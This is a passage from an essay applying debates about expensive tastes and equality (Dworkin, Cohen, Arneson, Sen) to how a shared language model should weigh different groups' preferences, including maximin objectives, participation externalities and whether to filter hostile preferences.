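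| Division of the £20 | Steve's welfare | Harry's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 each | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Steve £16.67, Harry £3.33 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Harry £20 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Equalising welfare produces the middle row, as does maximising the lower of the two welfare levels. Harry loses 33 units so that Steve can gain fewer than 7. A weighted average would favour moving money to Steve only if his effective weight were at least 83%, although he is only one of two people.

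Cohen points out that an egalitarian cannot reject Steve's claim simply because meeting it would take so much from Harry. People with kidney failure also need far more than an ordinary share to reach ordinary welfare, and meeting their needs may lower everyone else's welfare considerably. That may be a reason to limit the help, but it is a reason based on total welfare, since refusing the patients would not distribute anything more equally. Cohen contrasts them with a man who shops at Fortnum's, an expensive London store, because he cannot be bothered to walk to the street market. If other people have to pay for his avoidable waste, they can object on grounds of equality itself. An egalitarian argument against Louis therefore has to identify something about him besides how expensive his tastes are.

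Dworkin also has an argument against equality of welfare that does not depend on expensive tastes. He imagines Jack and Jill, who have equal resources, similar health and careers, and about the same day-to-day enjoyment. Jack thinks that any busy, engaged life is valuable. Jill has much higher standards and thinks that her life, like most lives, has little value. She would therefore rate the overall success of her life lower than Jack would rate his. But it would be odd to take money from Jack for that reason, because the two differ in their beliefs about what makes a life good, not in how their lives are going.

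Dworkin concludes that a low rating matters only when the person has reasonable grounds for regret. Nobody can reasonably regret lacking supernatural powers, or lacking a life that would take an unfairly large share of the world's resources. But then we must know what a fair share is before we can measure the welfare we meant to equalise. Dworkin thinks this defeats equality of overall success as an ideal. Cohen replies that Dworkin has not ruled out defining fair shares as whatever gives people equal opportunities for welfare, in which case the argument leads back to a form of welfare.

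### The auction and the insurance market

To equalise resources, egalitarians need a way to tell when two different collections of things are equal. Dworkin proposes an auction, which teaching notes from Pomona College explain. In his example, people arrive on a desert island where nobody owns anything, receive equal means of payment and bid for everything on it. The division is equal if it passes Dworkin's "envy test", which requires that nobody would prefer someone else's bundle of goods to their own.

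The auction makes each person's share depend on what other people want. If many islanders want claret and there are few bottles, Louis has to pay a high price because others want the bottles he takes. If only one sculptor wants driftwood, it costs almost nothing. Measured by auction price, a small flat in Manhattan can equal a large ranch in Wyoming. Louis may end up less satisfied than his neighbour who lives on beans, but he could have bought the beans and preferred not to. He therefore does not envy his neighbour's bundle and has no claim to more.

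An unusual taste can therefore be very cheap to satisfy, as the driftwood example shows. But if a product costs less per unit when many people buy it, a taste can be expensive because few people share it.

Equality at the auction does not last, because some people lose their crops and others fall ill. Dworkin distinguishes option luck, the result of a gamble a person chose to take, from brute luck, which does not result from such a choice. Two people who make the same bet and get different results have been equal in the relevant way. Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck, since someone who could have insured a house against earthquakes but spent the money on a holiday has taken a gamble.

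Nobody can buy insurance against a disability they were born with. Dworkin therefore asks how much cover people would have bought, on average, if they had not known whether they had the disability. The state collects the premiums as taxes and pays out the cover. Suppose 1 person in 100 has a condition, and the average person would have bought cover worth £20,000. In a population of 1,000, a tax of £200 per person raises £200,000, enough to pay £20,000 to each of the ten people affected.

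Dworkin separates the blind child from the playboy by imagining customers who decide what to insure knowing what they value in life but not what disabilities they have. He treats their tastes as part of the person buying the insurance, and blindness as a circumstance that person has to deal with. *Liberalism, justice, and markets (2000)* sums up the aim as a distribution that is "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". However, if a person wishes to be rid of a taste because it gets in the way of the life he wants to lead, Dworkin calls it a craving and treats it as a handicap.

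The Pomona notes raise two worries. The first is that an insurance policy nobody actually bought does not obviously turn brute luck into the result of a choice. The second is that the average customer might choose a level of cover that leaves some disabled people without adequate food or housing.

Cohen's objections go further, because he doubts that resources are all that egalitarians care about. He imagines a man who can move his arms unusually well but suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. Most egalitarians would want him to have the medicine, even though he lacks no ability that other people have. Cohen thinks that saying he lacks the ability to avoid pain only describes a loss of welfare in the language of resources. In a more ordinary case, some people need heavier clothes and more fuel than others to be comfortable in winter. By Dworkin's definition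 they have an expensive taste for warmth, but few people would tell them to put up with the cold.

### Equal opportunity for welfare

The fourth step of Dworkin's argument assumes that nobody can explain why Louis has no claim without giving up on welfare. Arneson (1989) showed that there is such an explanation. Perhaps justice requires equal opportunities for welfare rather than equal amounts of it.

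Equal opportunity for welfare can be defined by treating each person's life as a tree of possible choices. Two people have equal opportunity, roughly, if the best series of choices that each could reasonably make would bring the same expected welfare, the second-best series would also bring the same, and so on. Suppose that Louis and a neighbour could each keep their simple tastes and expect 10 units of welfare, or cultivate a taste for claret and expect 4. If only Louis cultivates the taste, their welfare becomes unequal, but he has no claim because their opportunities were equal. He would have a claim if he had grown up with the taste and had never been able to do better than 4.

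In *Description of Research*, Arneson explains that Dworkin had conflated two questions. One is whether justice concerns what people end up with or what they had the chance to get. The other is whether to measure this in welfare or in resources. Dworkin had compared two of the four possible positions, equal outcomes in welfare and equal opportunities for resources. Louis's case is a problem for equal outcomes in welfare, but it is no reason to prefer resources to opportunities for welfare.

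Arneson also argues that costly preferences cause problems for some forms of equality of resources. Suppose people's talents go into the auction along with everything else. A talented person's time is worth a lot to others, so she has to pay a high price to keep it for herself, while someone with less talent can buy free time cheaply. If the two are alike in every other way, the talented person will find it much harder to live the life she wants. Dworkin keeps talents out of his auction, so this argument does not apply to his version. It does show that a price set by other people's demand can burden people for something that is not their fault.

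Applying equal opportunity for welfare requires deciding when people are responsible for their choices. Stanford University's guide to the idea gives the example of children who would rather play than work hard at school. They do not seem responsible for that choice until they reach a certain age. The guide also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued in 1999 that this kind of theory focuses on how much people have and neglects whether they relate to one another as equals.

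### Choice and luck

Dworkin would compensate people for poor resources but not for costly preferences. Cohen agrees with Arneson that this is the wrong distinction. Cohen thinks compensation should depend on whether a disadvantage is bad luck or something the person is responsible for, and that both poor resources and costly preferences can be either. Someone who is stuck with a costly taste has as good a claim as someone born with a weak back, while someone who recklessly wastes a talent has no better claim than someone who recklessly acquires a taste for claret.

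Cohen, like Dworkin, would refuse to subsidise Louis, but his reason is that Louis chose to develop the taste. The two theories differ on Paul and Fred. Fred loves fishing, which is cheap because so many people do it. Paul loves photography but cannot afford it, and he could not have helped disliking fishing. Under Dworkin's envy test, Paul has no complaint, since he can afford to go fishing as easily as Fred can. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, much as towns subsidise leisure centres.

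Cohen asks whether a person could have avoided a disadvantage and whether he could overcome it now. If he could have avoided it, he has no claim. If he could not have avoided it but can overcome it now, he can ask for help overcoming it, and for compensation only if that would be cheaper. The same reasoning applies to what Dworkin calls cravings. Cohen suspects that we sympathise with people who have cravings because they cannot help having them, not because they wish the cravings away. Some people with cravings have never reflected on them enough to wish them away, and it would be unfair to refuse them help for that reason.

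Cohen wants to equalise what he calls access to advantage, which includes resources as well as welfare. He uses the example of Jude to explain why he thinks both are necessary. Jude is very easy to please, but after reading Hemingway he develops a taste for watching bullfights. Suppose most people need £100 to reach ordinary welfare, and Jude once needed £60 but now needs £80. Equal opportunity for welfare leaves him with £60 because he chose the new taste, while equality of resources gives him £100. Cohen thinks Jude can fairly have the £80 he needs to go to Spain, and can also fairly accept less than £100 because he gets so much out of what he has.

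Cohen's view requires distinguishing chosen tastes from unchosen ones. He admits that this may land political philosophy in the problem of free will, and says that this is "just tough luck". But he does not need a sharp line, because choices can be more or less genuine. The more relevant information a person had when he acquired a taste, the less he can complain about its cost. This makes the theory less dependent on metaphysics, but no easier to apply. An official would have to know how each person acquired his tastes, which a list of his current preferences does not show.

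Cohen changed his theory in response to a case from Scanlon. Some religions make their followers feel very guilty. The followers usually did not choose their religion, so their guilt looks like bad luck. Yet it would be strange for them to ask for compensation, because they think they ought to feel guilty. Under Cohen's revised theory, a disadvantage deserves compensation only if the person did not choose it and would also choose to be without it. The believers fail the second condition because they would not choose to be without their guilt. A lover of difficult modern music may be glad of her taste, but she does not value its expense and would gladly be rid of it, so she can still qualify for compensation.

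### Does the choice test collapse into equality of welfare?

Dworkin replied that equal opportunity for welfare "turns out to be equality of welfare under a different name". Louis chose to cultivate his taste for claret because he already wanted to be a person of refined taste, a desire he had not chosen. Every cultivated taste similarly comes from an earlier one that the person did not cultivate. So if people have a claim whenever a disadvantage goes back to something they did not choose, every expensive taste supports a claim, including Louis's.

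The philosopher Nils Holtug has defended the choice test, arguing that Dworkin has shown neither that it collapses in this way nor that its notion of luck is defective. The collapse depends on a demanding premise, that people are responsible for a choice only if they also chose the desires behind it. Hardly anyone accepts this premise in other cases. A gambler did not choose to enjoy risk, but Dworkin still expects him to bear his losses. Dworkin can answer that the gambler is responsible because he identifies with his liking for risk, whether or not he chose it. Cohen cannot use that answer, but he does not have to accept the premise. If responsibility comes in degrees, Louis can be responsible enough to pay for his own claret without having chosen everything about himself.

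Cohen made his position harder to defend in his 2004 essay "Expensive Taste Rides Again", which Knight examines. He made two changes, one of which concerns prices. Suppose Steve taught himself to like steak when steak and hamburgers both cost £2, and he could not have foreseen that steak would rise to £10. He is responsible for liking steak but not for the taste being expensive. Cohen now says explicitly that responsibility for the expense is what counts, so Steve has a claim. Dworkin distinguishes bad preference luck, which is bad luck in having a preference that turns out to be costly, from bad price luck, which is bad luck in what the preference costs.

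The other change concerns tastes based on a judgement that their object is valuable, unlike brute tastes such as Cohen's liking for Diet Coke. Cohen came to think it unreasonable to expect people to give up or avoid judgement-based tastes, even if they could, because they would have to act against their own convictions. So people can have a claim to compensation even for an expensive taste that they chose. This almost reverses the position of Dworkin, who refuses compensation for tastes that people identify with and offers it for those they would rather not have.

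Knight asks which chosen tastes would still give no claim to compensation. If someone sets out to acquire a taste, he must see some point in doing so, which is already a judgement of value. If he tries a drink out of curiosity and finds he cannot do without it, he could have avoided the taste only by acting against his judgement that trying new things is worthwhile. Knight also considers a man who chooses his drinks by rolling dice. The man has no opinion about Diet Coke, but he believes in living by the dice and would have had to go against that belief to refuse the drink. If these indirect judgements count, almost every chosen taste supports a claim, and Cohen's view comes very close to equality of welfare. If they do not, the theory treats people differently because of a small difference in how their tastes arose, which seems arbitrary.

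Knight's argument relies on Cohen's own reason for excusing people, not on Dworkin's premise about unchosen desires, so it would hold even if people were fully responsible for many of their choices. It is therefore more damaging to the 2004 theory than Dworkin's reply is to the earlier one. Cohen does seem to want exceptions for snobs, who like things because they are expensive, and for people who gamble on being able to afford a taste later. But snobs and gamblers also act on judgements of value, and Knight finds no reason in Cohen's account to treat them differently. Knight suggests, more cautiously, that a person's convictions might reduce his responsibility for a taste, and that how far they do so is a question for a theory of responsibility.

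Steve's case shows how the theories differ. The table gives the circumstances in which he would have a claim to more than his £10.

| Theory | When Steve has a claim |
|---|---|
| Equality of wealth | Never |
| Equality of welfare | Whenever his welfare is lower than Harry's |
| Dworkin's equality of resources | If he wishes he did not have the taste |
| Arneson, and Cohen in 1989 | If he did not choose the disadvantage |
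| Cohen in 2004 | If he could not foresee the price, or developed the taste because he thought it worthwhile |

Only equality of welfare assigns priority by present levels of satisfaction alone. A maximin rule based only on satisfaction does the same, so it gives Steve priority in all of these circumstances. Dworkin's critics do not defend that result. Arneson and Cohen kept welfare as part of the measure but added information about how people came to be badly off.

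### People who have learned to want little

Using a welfare measure also leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose Harry has only £4 and Steve has £16. Harry buys two hamburgers and gets 20 units of welfare, while Steve gets 16 from his steak. Steve has four times as much money but less welfare, so a maximin rule would transfer another 67p from Harry to Steve.

Harry may be content because he has a cheerful temperament, or because he has never been able to afford anything else. Sen and Williams observe that people under a severely oppressive regime may not dare to desire freedom, and that others may not desire it because they have never experienced it or because their society has taught them not to. They conclude that something can be valuable to people who do not want it. Philosophers call desires shaped by circumstances in this way adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's essay in the same volume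 takes its title, "Sour grapes", from the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes it cannot reach are not worth having.

The choice test is not much help here. Cohen's example is Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who is happy and, thanks to his sunny disposition, also has plenty of opportunity for happiness. He would not get a wheelchair under either equality of welfare or equal opportunity for welfare. Cohen thinks egalitarians would obviously put him on the list for one, though he allows that other people's misery might sometimes be more pressing. A person who has learned to expect little can likewise be highly satisfied with very few resources, so her opportunities for welfare look excellent.

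Measures based on resources do better, since they show that Harry has £4 and Steve £16. But adaptive preferences also complicate Rawls's defence of such measures. He credits people who have modest tastes with adjusting them to the income they could reasonably expect. That is sensible in a just society, but where some people can expect only an unfairly small income, it makes the unfairness easier to overlook. Rawls's argument against the epicure therefore works only if everyone starts from a fair share, as he intends, and asking people how satisfied they are cannot show whether they do.

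Cohen tries to avoid both mistakes by counting resources and welfare together as forms of advantage. He concedes that this combines very different things, and that he has no systematic way to compare one person's overall position with another's. If Harry is poor and content while Steve is rich and frustrated, each lacks something by Cohen's standard. But his theory does not yet determine which of them is worse off, and a maximin rule cannot be applied without that comparison.

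## What makes a preference expensive when everyone shares one model

Much of the argument about expensive tastes relies on people having separate budgets, as Steve and Harry do when each pays for his own meals. Groups that share a language model have no separate budgets, and they all get the same policy.

### From private goods to a shared policy

Dworkin refuses Louis extra resources because he already has a fair share. A fair share of a model's behaviour is harder to define. One candidate is an equal share of the decisions, so that a randomly drawn person decides each answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse such a rule, which economists call a random dictatorship. With groups A and E from the earlier example, the model would give response a 95% of the time and b 5% of the time, leaving A with a utility of 0.88 and E with 0.115. Louis can spend his whole income on claret without imposing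 his choice on anyone else. The members of E decide only one answer in twenty and have to accept A's choices for the other nineteen, so telling them to make do with their share is much harsher than telling Louis the same.

However, any number of people can use the same response, unlike a bottle of claret, which is gone once Louis drinks it. Fifty lovers of claret need ten times as much of it as five do, but each member of A loses 0.4 under response b whether E has five members or fifty. In a population of 100, A loses 38 units in total if E has five members, or 7.6 per member of E. If E has twenty members, A loses 32, or 1.6 per member of E. *Choosing Expensive Tastes* (Kaplow, 2006) points out that popularity can either raise or lower the price of ordinary goods. In a shared model, the loss to others per person with a taste only falls as more people share it.

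How expensive a taste is also depends on which responses the model can give. E was expensive when the choice was between a and b, and much less so once c was available. In practice, a developer may never find c. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, but nobody can choose the religious answer if the model never produces it.

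A survey of 15,000 people in five countries found that preferences varied widely within each country. But the English responses of 21 language models nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values 15% of the time on average. When they asked a single model to write four answers together with diverse values, this rose to 60%. A group may therefore look expensive because of how the developer generated the options.

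Finally, it makes little sense to ask whether a group chose its taste. MaxMin-RLHF forms groups by clustering people who make similar choices, so the group did not exist before it had the taste. Its members may have acquired the taste in different ways. Cohen remarks that people often don't choose their religion any more than they choose their first language, since both come with upbringing, but a cluster of religious users would probably include some converts. Data on which responses people preferred does not show how they acquired their tastes. Rawls's suggestion that people should fit their aims to their fair share has a similar problem, since only the members of a cluster, not the cluster itself, can revise their aims.

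### Measuring the loss to others

Without prices, we can measure the cost of a taste by what other people lose when the model takes it into account. Wojtowicz and colleagues define the participation externality of person $n$ on person $m$ as

$$\Gamma_{n,m} = U_m(\hat{\theta}) - U_m(\hat{\theta}_{-n})$$

Here $U_m$ is the welfare that $m$ gets from a model, $\hat{\theta}$ is the model trained on everyone's preferences, and $\hat{\theta}_{-n}$ is the model trained without those of $n$. A negative number means that including $n$ makes $m$ worse off. If $w_m$ is the weight given to person $m$, the total effect on everyone else is

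$$\Gamma_{n,-n} = \sum_{m \neq n} w_m\, \Gamma_{n,m}$$

The researchers compare this to the payment in a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, in which each participant pays for the loss their presence causes the others. It is also close to Dworkin's own idea of cost. In a passage Cohen quotes, Dworkin measures the expense of people's choices by "what other people want for their lives". But Louis pays the auction price with his own money, while the other users of a shared model bear the loss themselves.

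The formula also works for groups. Without E, the maximin policy would always give response a, and A would get 0.9. With E, the policy always gives b, and A gets 0.5. The externality of E on each member of A is therefore −0.4, or −0.38 after multiplying by A's 95% share of the population. The table gives the losses for all three versions of the example, under maximin and under the population average.

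| Version | Rule | Loss to each member of A from including E | Loss to each member of E from including A |
|---|---|---|---|
| E values b at 0.4 | Maximin | 0.40 | 0 |
| E values b at 0.4 | Average | 0 | 0.30 |
| E values b at 0.8 | Maximin | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| E values b at 0.8 | Average | 0 | 0.70 |
| c is available | Maximin | 0.10 | 0 |
| c is available | Average | 0 | 0.60 |

Under averaging, E does not make A worse off, because the model always gives A its favourite response. The members of E bear the loss instead. The participation externality therefore depends on the rule as well as on the taste, and it can be low either because a group is easy to please or because the model ignores it.

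The figure also depends on whom we remove. If E has five members and we remove only one, the other four are still the worst off, and the maximin policy does not change. Each member has an externality of zero, although the group as a whole leaves every member of A 0.4 worse off. To measure the externality of a taste, we have to remove everyone who shares it.

### Four groups with the same low score

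A maximin objective would give the same priority to these four small groups, which have equally low scores for different reasons:

- The recipe group wants recipes to give quantities by weight as well as by volume. This is unusual among the model's users, but it adds only a few words to an answer.
- The verse group wants every answer in verse.
- The screen-reader group consists of blind people who use software that reads text aloud. They want answers without charts or elaborate layouts, which the software handles badly.
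- The noisy group is about as satisfied as everyone else, but its data are poor.

Noise in a group's recorded choices can lower its score. Suppose a group prefers the model's usual response to the alternative 90% of the time. With scores centred on zero, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that response a score of about 1.1. If half of the group's recorded choices were random clicks, only 70% would favour the response, and its estimated score would be about 0.4. The group already gets its preferred response, so no change of policy can raise its score on this question. It may therefore remain the worst-off group throughout training. Training would then follow any slight leanings that appeared by chance in the group's random clicks on other questions.

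A developer can use participation externalities to separate the recipe group, which makes others only slightly worse off, from the verse and screen-reader groups. But the verse and screen-reader groups could both have exactly the utilities of E, so to tell them apart the developer has to know why their members want what they want. Noise is easier to detect, because a developer can ask people the same question twice. In one dataset analysed by Wojtowicz and colleagues, about who should receive a donated kidney, 23% of the comparisons repeated an earlier question, and people answered differently on 6.9% of the repeats.

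The theories of fairness also treat the groups differently. The table applies them as if everyone in a group had acquired their taste in the same way. The column for Cohen follows his 1989 view.

| Group | Dworkin | Cohen | Need-based view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | No extra claim, but a fair share would easily cover the cost | A claim if members could not help having the taste | No urgent claim, but little reason to refuse |
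| Verse | No claim, unless members wish to be rid of the taste | A claim if members could not help having the taste | No claim |
| Screen-reader | A claim, because of a disability | A claim, if members could not have avoided the disability | A claim |
| Noisy | No claim | No claim | No claim |

The verse group is the hardest case for Cohen. Even members who deliberately took up verse could not have foreseen how many other people would come to use the same model and dislike verse, so they could call it bad luck that their preference is expensive.

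A need-based view does not have to settle how the taste arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* discusses claims of need as reasons for action in their own right. But the verse group cannot establish such a claim just by saying that it needs verse. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, contrasts the need for a friend or for rent money with the need for a match to light a cigarette, which lacks the same moral weight. On his analysis, a person has a need when the expected quality of their life depends on the thing in a certain way. A blind person's life plausibly depends in this way on being able to use the answers at all, while very few people's lives would depend on having them in verse. This agrees with Scanlon's view that urgency depends on more than the strength of a preference, and it also leaves open whose judgement of urgency counts.

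Dworkin, Cohen and the need-based view agree about the screen-reader group, but none of them bases the group's claim on dissatisfaction alone. Like Cohen's Tiny Tim, blind users could be content despite their disability. If they rated the model highly, maximin would give them no priority and could give all of it to a dissatisfied verse group.

### The costly few in the Community Alignment data

Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured participation externalities with real preferences, using Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Wojtowicz's team estimated how much each of the 2,387 annotators who had given at least 20 responses cared about 15 features of an answer. They then calculated the model with the highest average welfare, and others that maximised the average while guaranteeing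 each person a minimum.

Under the first model, some annotators did worse than they would have if the model had chosen between responses at random. The guarantees limited these losses but lowered the average, because a small number of people's guarantees forced the model away from the best average. If one of those people left, their guarantee would no longer apply and the others would gain. In one version, nobody could fall below the random level by more than 5% of the most that person could have gained. A "small set" of annotators, whose size the researchers do not report, then accounted for almost all of the externalities, meaning the losses that guarantees imposed on others.

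The mathematics would produce much the same pattern whatever the annotators wanted, so this result is weak evidence that a few people with expensive tastes impose most of the cost. The calculation is a linear problem with 15 dimensions, one for each feature, so at most 15 guarantees can constrain the solution, apart from ties. Everyone else affects the result only through a weight of 1 in 2,387 in the average. About 15 people at most, or 0.6% of the annotators, could therefore have caused nearly all of the cost. With more features, the number could be larger.

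Removing people one at a time also hides tastes that several people share, as with E's five members. The people with the largest measured externalities may therefore be those whose tastes nobody else shares, while a sizeable group with a more expensive taste goes unnoticed. This matters for MaxMin-RLHF, which protects groups rather than individuals.

Some of the few people whose protection most reduces others' welfare may appear extreme partly because their data are noisy. The researchers randomly split each person's comparisons into two halves and estimated the externalities separately from each. On Community Alignment, with about 57 comparisons per person, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. On the kidney data, with 480 comparisons per person, they correlated at 0.90. When estimates are this noisy, the most extreme ones tend to contain the largest errors, and a guarantee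 is most likely to constrain the model when a person's estimated preferences are extreme. The study shows that protecting everyone lowers average welfare, but not how common expensive tastes are or whether the people whose protection lowered it had unusual tastes, unmet needs or unreliable data.

### Does "expensive" only mean "in a minority"?

If a taste becomes cheaper as more people share it, calling a minority's taste expensive may only mean that few people have it. Paul, Cohen's photographer, could make the same complaint. Suppose that A and E swap sizes, so that E has 95 members and A has 5, while each group's preferences stay the same. A now loses a total of 2 units, instead of 38, when b is chosen over a. Even maximizing the plain average would then lead to b.

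The objection is right about total loss. But we can also compare what one person loses with what another gains, which does not depend on the size of the groups. In the original example, when the response switches from a to b, each member of A loses 0.4 and each member of E gains 0.3. If E values b at 0.8, each member of E gains 0.7 instead. The majority's taste is then expensive by this measure, because giving A its favourite response gains each of its members 0.4 while each member of E loses 0.7. If c is available, switching from a to c means that each member of A loses 0.1 and each member of E gains 0.6, so E's taste is not expensive by this measure even though E is still small.

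How expensive a group's taste is therefore differs from how large the group is, provided that a unit of utility means the same for both groups. Comparisons between responses cannot establish that it does. A developer who looks only at total losses will tend to find a minority's tastes expensive, whatever those tastes are.

Most of these losses arise only because everyone gets the same response. If the model could give a to A and b to E, A would have a utility of 0.9 and E would have 0.4. A maximin objective would still give all the weight to E, whose utility is lowest, but neither would lose anything because of the other. A lover of verse could ask for verse, and a blind user could turn on an accessibility setting. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that when a system has little effect on other people, it is no great loss if each party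 runs its own version, but that disagreement becomes more dangerous when those effects are large. They also note that some assistants already let users switch between modes.

Tailoring answers to each user works well for most differences of style, but it depends on the model knowing what each user wants. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods struggled to learn some common preferences, including those for traditional values, when the candidate answers were too alike. People who have not stated a preference also need a default, and a blind person using a tool for the first time must be able to find the setting. Some answers, such as a summary sent to a whole office, have many readers, and giving each reader a different version would change the task.

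Tailoring also means that developers again have resources to divide, since each additional style takes annotators' time, training data and testing. A developer could give every group an equal budget for this work and tell the verse group to do what it can with its share, much as Dworkin tells Louis. Dworkin's reasons for giving blind users more than an equal share would then apply as well.

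## Groups whose preferences harm others

We can call a group's preference harmful when the group gets its satisfaction from another group's loss. People who enjoy the humiliation of others have a harmful preference, because an answer that hurt nobody would disappoint them. A preference for verse is not harmful in this sense, even if verse annoys other people. Their annoyance is only a side effect, and someone who loves verse would be glad to learn that nobody else minded it.

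### Half the answers demeaning

Suppose that group H wants demeaning answers to questions about a religious minority, group T. H values neutral answers at 0.2 and demeaning ones at 0.8, while T values them at 0.9 and 0.1. If the model gives demeaning answers with probability $q$, the utilities are

$$u_H = 0.2 + 0.6q \qquad\qquad u_T = 0.9 - 0.8q$$

Both groups are at 0.5 when $q = 0.5$, and any other value of $q$ puts one group below that. Maximin therefore makes half the answers demeaning. H's effective weight is 0.8/1.4, or 57%, regardless of the group's size.

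A developer could hope to find a compromise like response c for A and E, but no such compromise can exist for H and T if H cares only about how T fares. The numbers above fit the formula $u_H = 0.875 - 0.75u_T$, so H's utility falls below 0.5 whenever T's rises above 0.5. Therefore, no response can raise the minimum above 0.5.

The example assumes that the developer collected preferences from T's members. If it did not, T has no group utility, and satisfying H's preference appears to harm no one. The same is true of a group that wants help defrauding people who never use the model.

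### Reasons for leaving some preferences out

Philosophers first discussed harmful preferences as a problem for utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total utility. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) recounts Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority that finds even the presence of a small minority disagreeable. If the majority is large enough, its relief at removing the minority outweighs whatever the minority suffers.

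Maximin does better than averaging in that case. Once H makes up more than 57% of the population, averaging makes every answer demeaning and leaves T at 0.1, whereas maximin leaves T at 0.5. But maximin would still accommodate H if H were small, whereas averaging would ignore it. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by arguing that the troubling cases require hatred of a fantastic intensity. Chang replies that a large enough ratio of haters to victims would also produce them. Under maximin, a hostile group can get demeaning answers without intense hatred or large numbers if its utility is low enough.

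Sen's objection applies to any rule that depends only on utilities, including maximin. He compares two societies. In one, the government redistributes wealth from a richer person to a poorer one. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. If the gains and losses in utility are the same in both societies, such a rule cannot rank the first above the second.

Rawls similarly objected that the pleasure people take in discriminating against others, or in subjecting them to a lesser liberty, should not count equally with other satisfactions. Cohen separates this objection from the argument about expensive tastes. He accepts that it defeats equality of welfare in its simple form, but he thinks egalitarians can still measure welfare if they move to something like "equality of inoffensive welfare". The corresponding change to maximin would be to maximise the lowest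 inoffensive utility, which requires a way to tell which satisfactions are offensive.

In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", an essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Harsanyi would exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, even when they would survive full information and careful reasoning. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". On this view, H's wishes about recipes or tax advice would keep their full weight.

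Dworkin's broader test separates personal preferences, about what a person gets, from external preferences, about what other people get. He argues that utilitarians should count only the first kind. The entry *Preference* in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy gives an example in which my wish to be rich counts, and so does yours, but my wish that you should be poor does not. Dworkin would also exclude kindly wishes if they favour some people over others. Chang's example is a white man who takes some pleasure in the success of black people but more in the success of other whites. If such wishes counted, a person's prospects would depend on how much other people liked him as well as on what those people needed for themselves.

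Some critics of utilitarianism conclude that we should abandon utilities and rely on rights to protect people from each other's preferences. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, argues that if some preferences are "dirty", we should see whether we can launder them before we discard them all. He thinks that abandoning utilities seems necessary only because theorists treat a preference as a bare ranking and ignore the reasons behind it. Chang describes his method as an input filter that excludes certain classes of preference from the sum of utilities. These writers were mostly thinking of sums, but a developer could also apply a filter before maximin.

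### Who draws the line

Harsanyi admits in a footnote that he lacks a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. Dworkin has a definition, but his reason for using it is disputed. He called counting external preferences "double counting". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that ignoring them is undercounting, since it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang thinks the charge persuades only those who have already decided that external preferences should not count. Dworkin later said that he had meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it.

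His better argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. A utilitarian who believes that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight cannot be neutral about this wish, because it contradicts that belief. Chang objects that this argument would also exclude the political wishes of Rawls's followers, who reject utilitarianism too, but would allow favouritism that does not rest on any political theory. He would instead count the preferences that an observer with equal concern for everybody would count. That test gives a good reason to disregard H's hostility, but H does not accept the premise of equal concern. The developer has to choose a moral premise for any filter, and some of the people the filter affects will reject it.

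The choice matters most for unpopular groups. Dworkin wanted to protect them from majorities who disapprove of how they live, such as people who would ban homosexuality or contraception. Yet his test could work against T. Suppose H's members read demeaning answers in private. T's wish that the model not produce them is partly a wish about what other people read, so a strict filter would remove that part, but it might keep H's enjoyment as a personal preference. Harsanyi's list would remove H's malice and keep T's objection. But the list also includes resentment, and a majority in charge of it could easily describe a mistreated minority's anger as resentment.

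### Can a preference be split?

Even when people agree on which preferences to exclude, a single choice can reflect both preferences that count and preferences that don't. In Dworkin's example, a white applicant to a law school may favour excluding black applicants because it improves his own chances, because he despises them, or for both reasons. Excluding preferences can also go too far when people live by their moral beliefs. Dworkin would disregard an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner following this advice would treat environmentalists' recycling as a distortion to correct, because their satisfaction from it would not count. Chang would count moral convictions about a person's own life and exclude those about how others live.

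Reward model data contain even less information about motives. Two annotators may choose the same cruel joke, one because they like its timing and the other because they like whom it hurts, and the dataset records the same choice for both. A developer could ask them why, but people with hostile motives would have reason to claim acceptable ones.

Maximin adds a difficulty that averaging avoids. H values demeaning answers 0.6 more than neutral ones. Suppose we somehow learn that 0.5 of this gap comes from hostility and 0.1 from a taste for blunt humour. We could remove the hostile part by lowering H's value for demeaning answers or by raising its value for neutral ones.

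| What we leave out of H's utility | Neutral | Demeaning | Demeaning answers under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Pleasure when the model demeans T | 0.2 | 0.3 | 78% |
| Displeasure when it does not | 0.7 | 0.8 | 22% |

T is worse off in the second row than with no filter, because H still scores 0.2 under neutral answers and now gains less from demeaning ones. If hostility accounted for the whole gap and we left H at 0.2 for both answers, the minimum would be 0.2 for any share of demeaning answers from zero to 87.5%, and maximin would rank those shares equally.

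An average would treat the second and third rows identically because it depends only on the gap. Maximin depends on levels of satisfaction, so to launder H's preferences, a developer must estimate how satisfied its members would be with neutral answers if they had no ill will toward T. Comparisons between answers do not contain this information, even when annotators report their motives honestly.

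### Bargaining with people who want the worst

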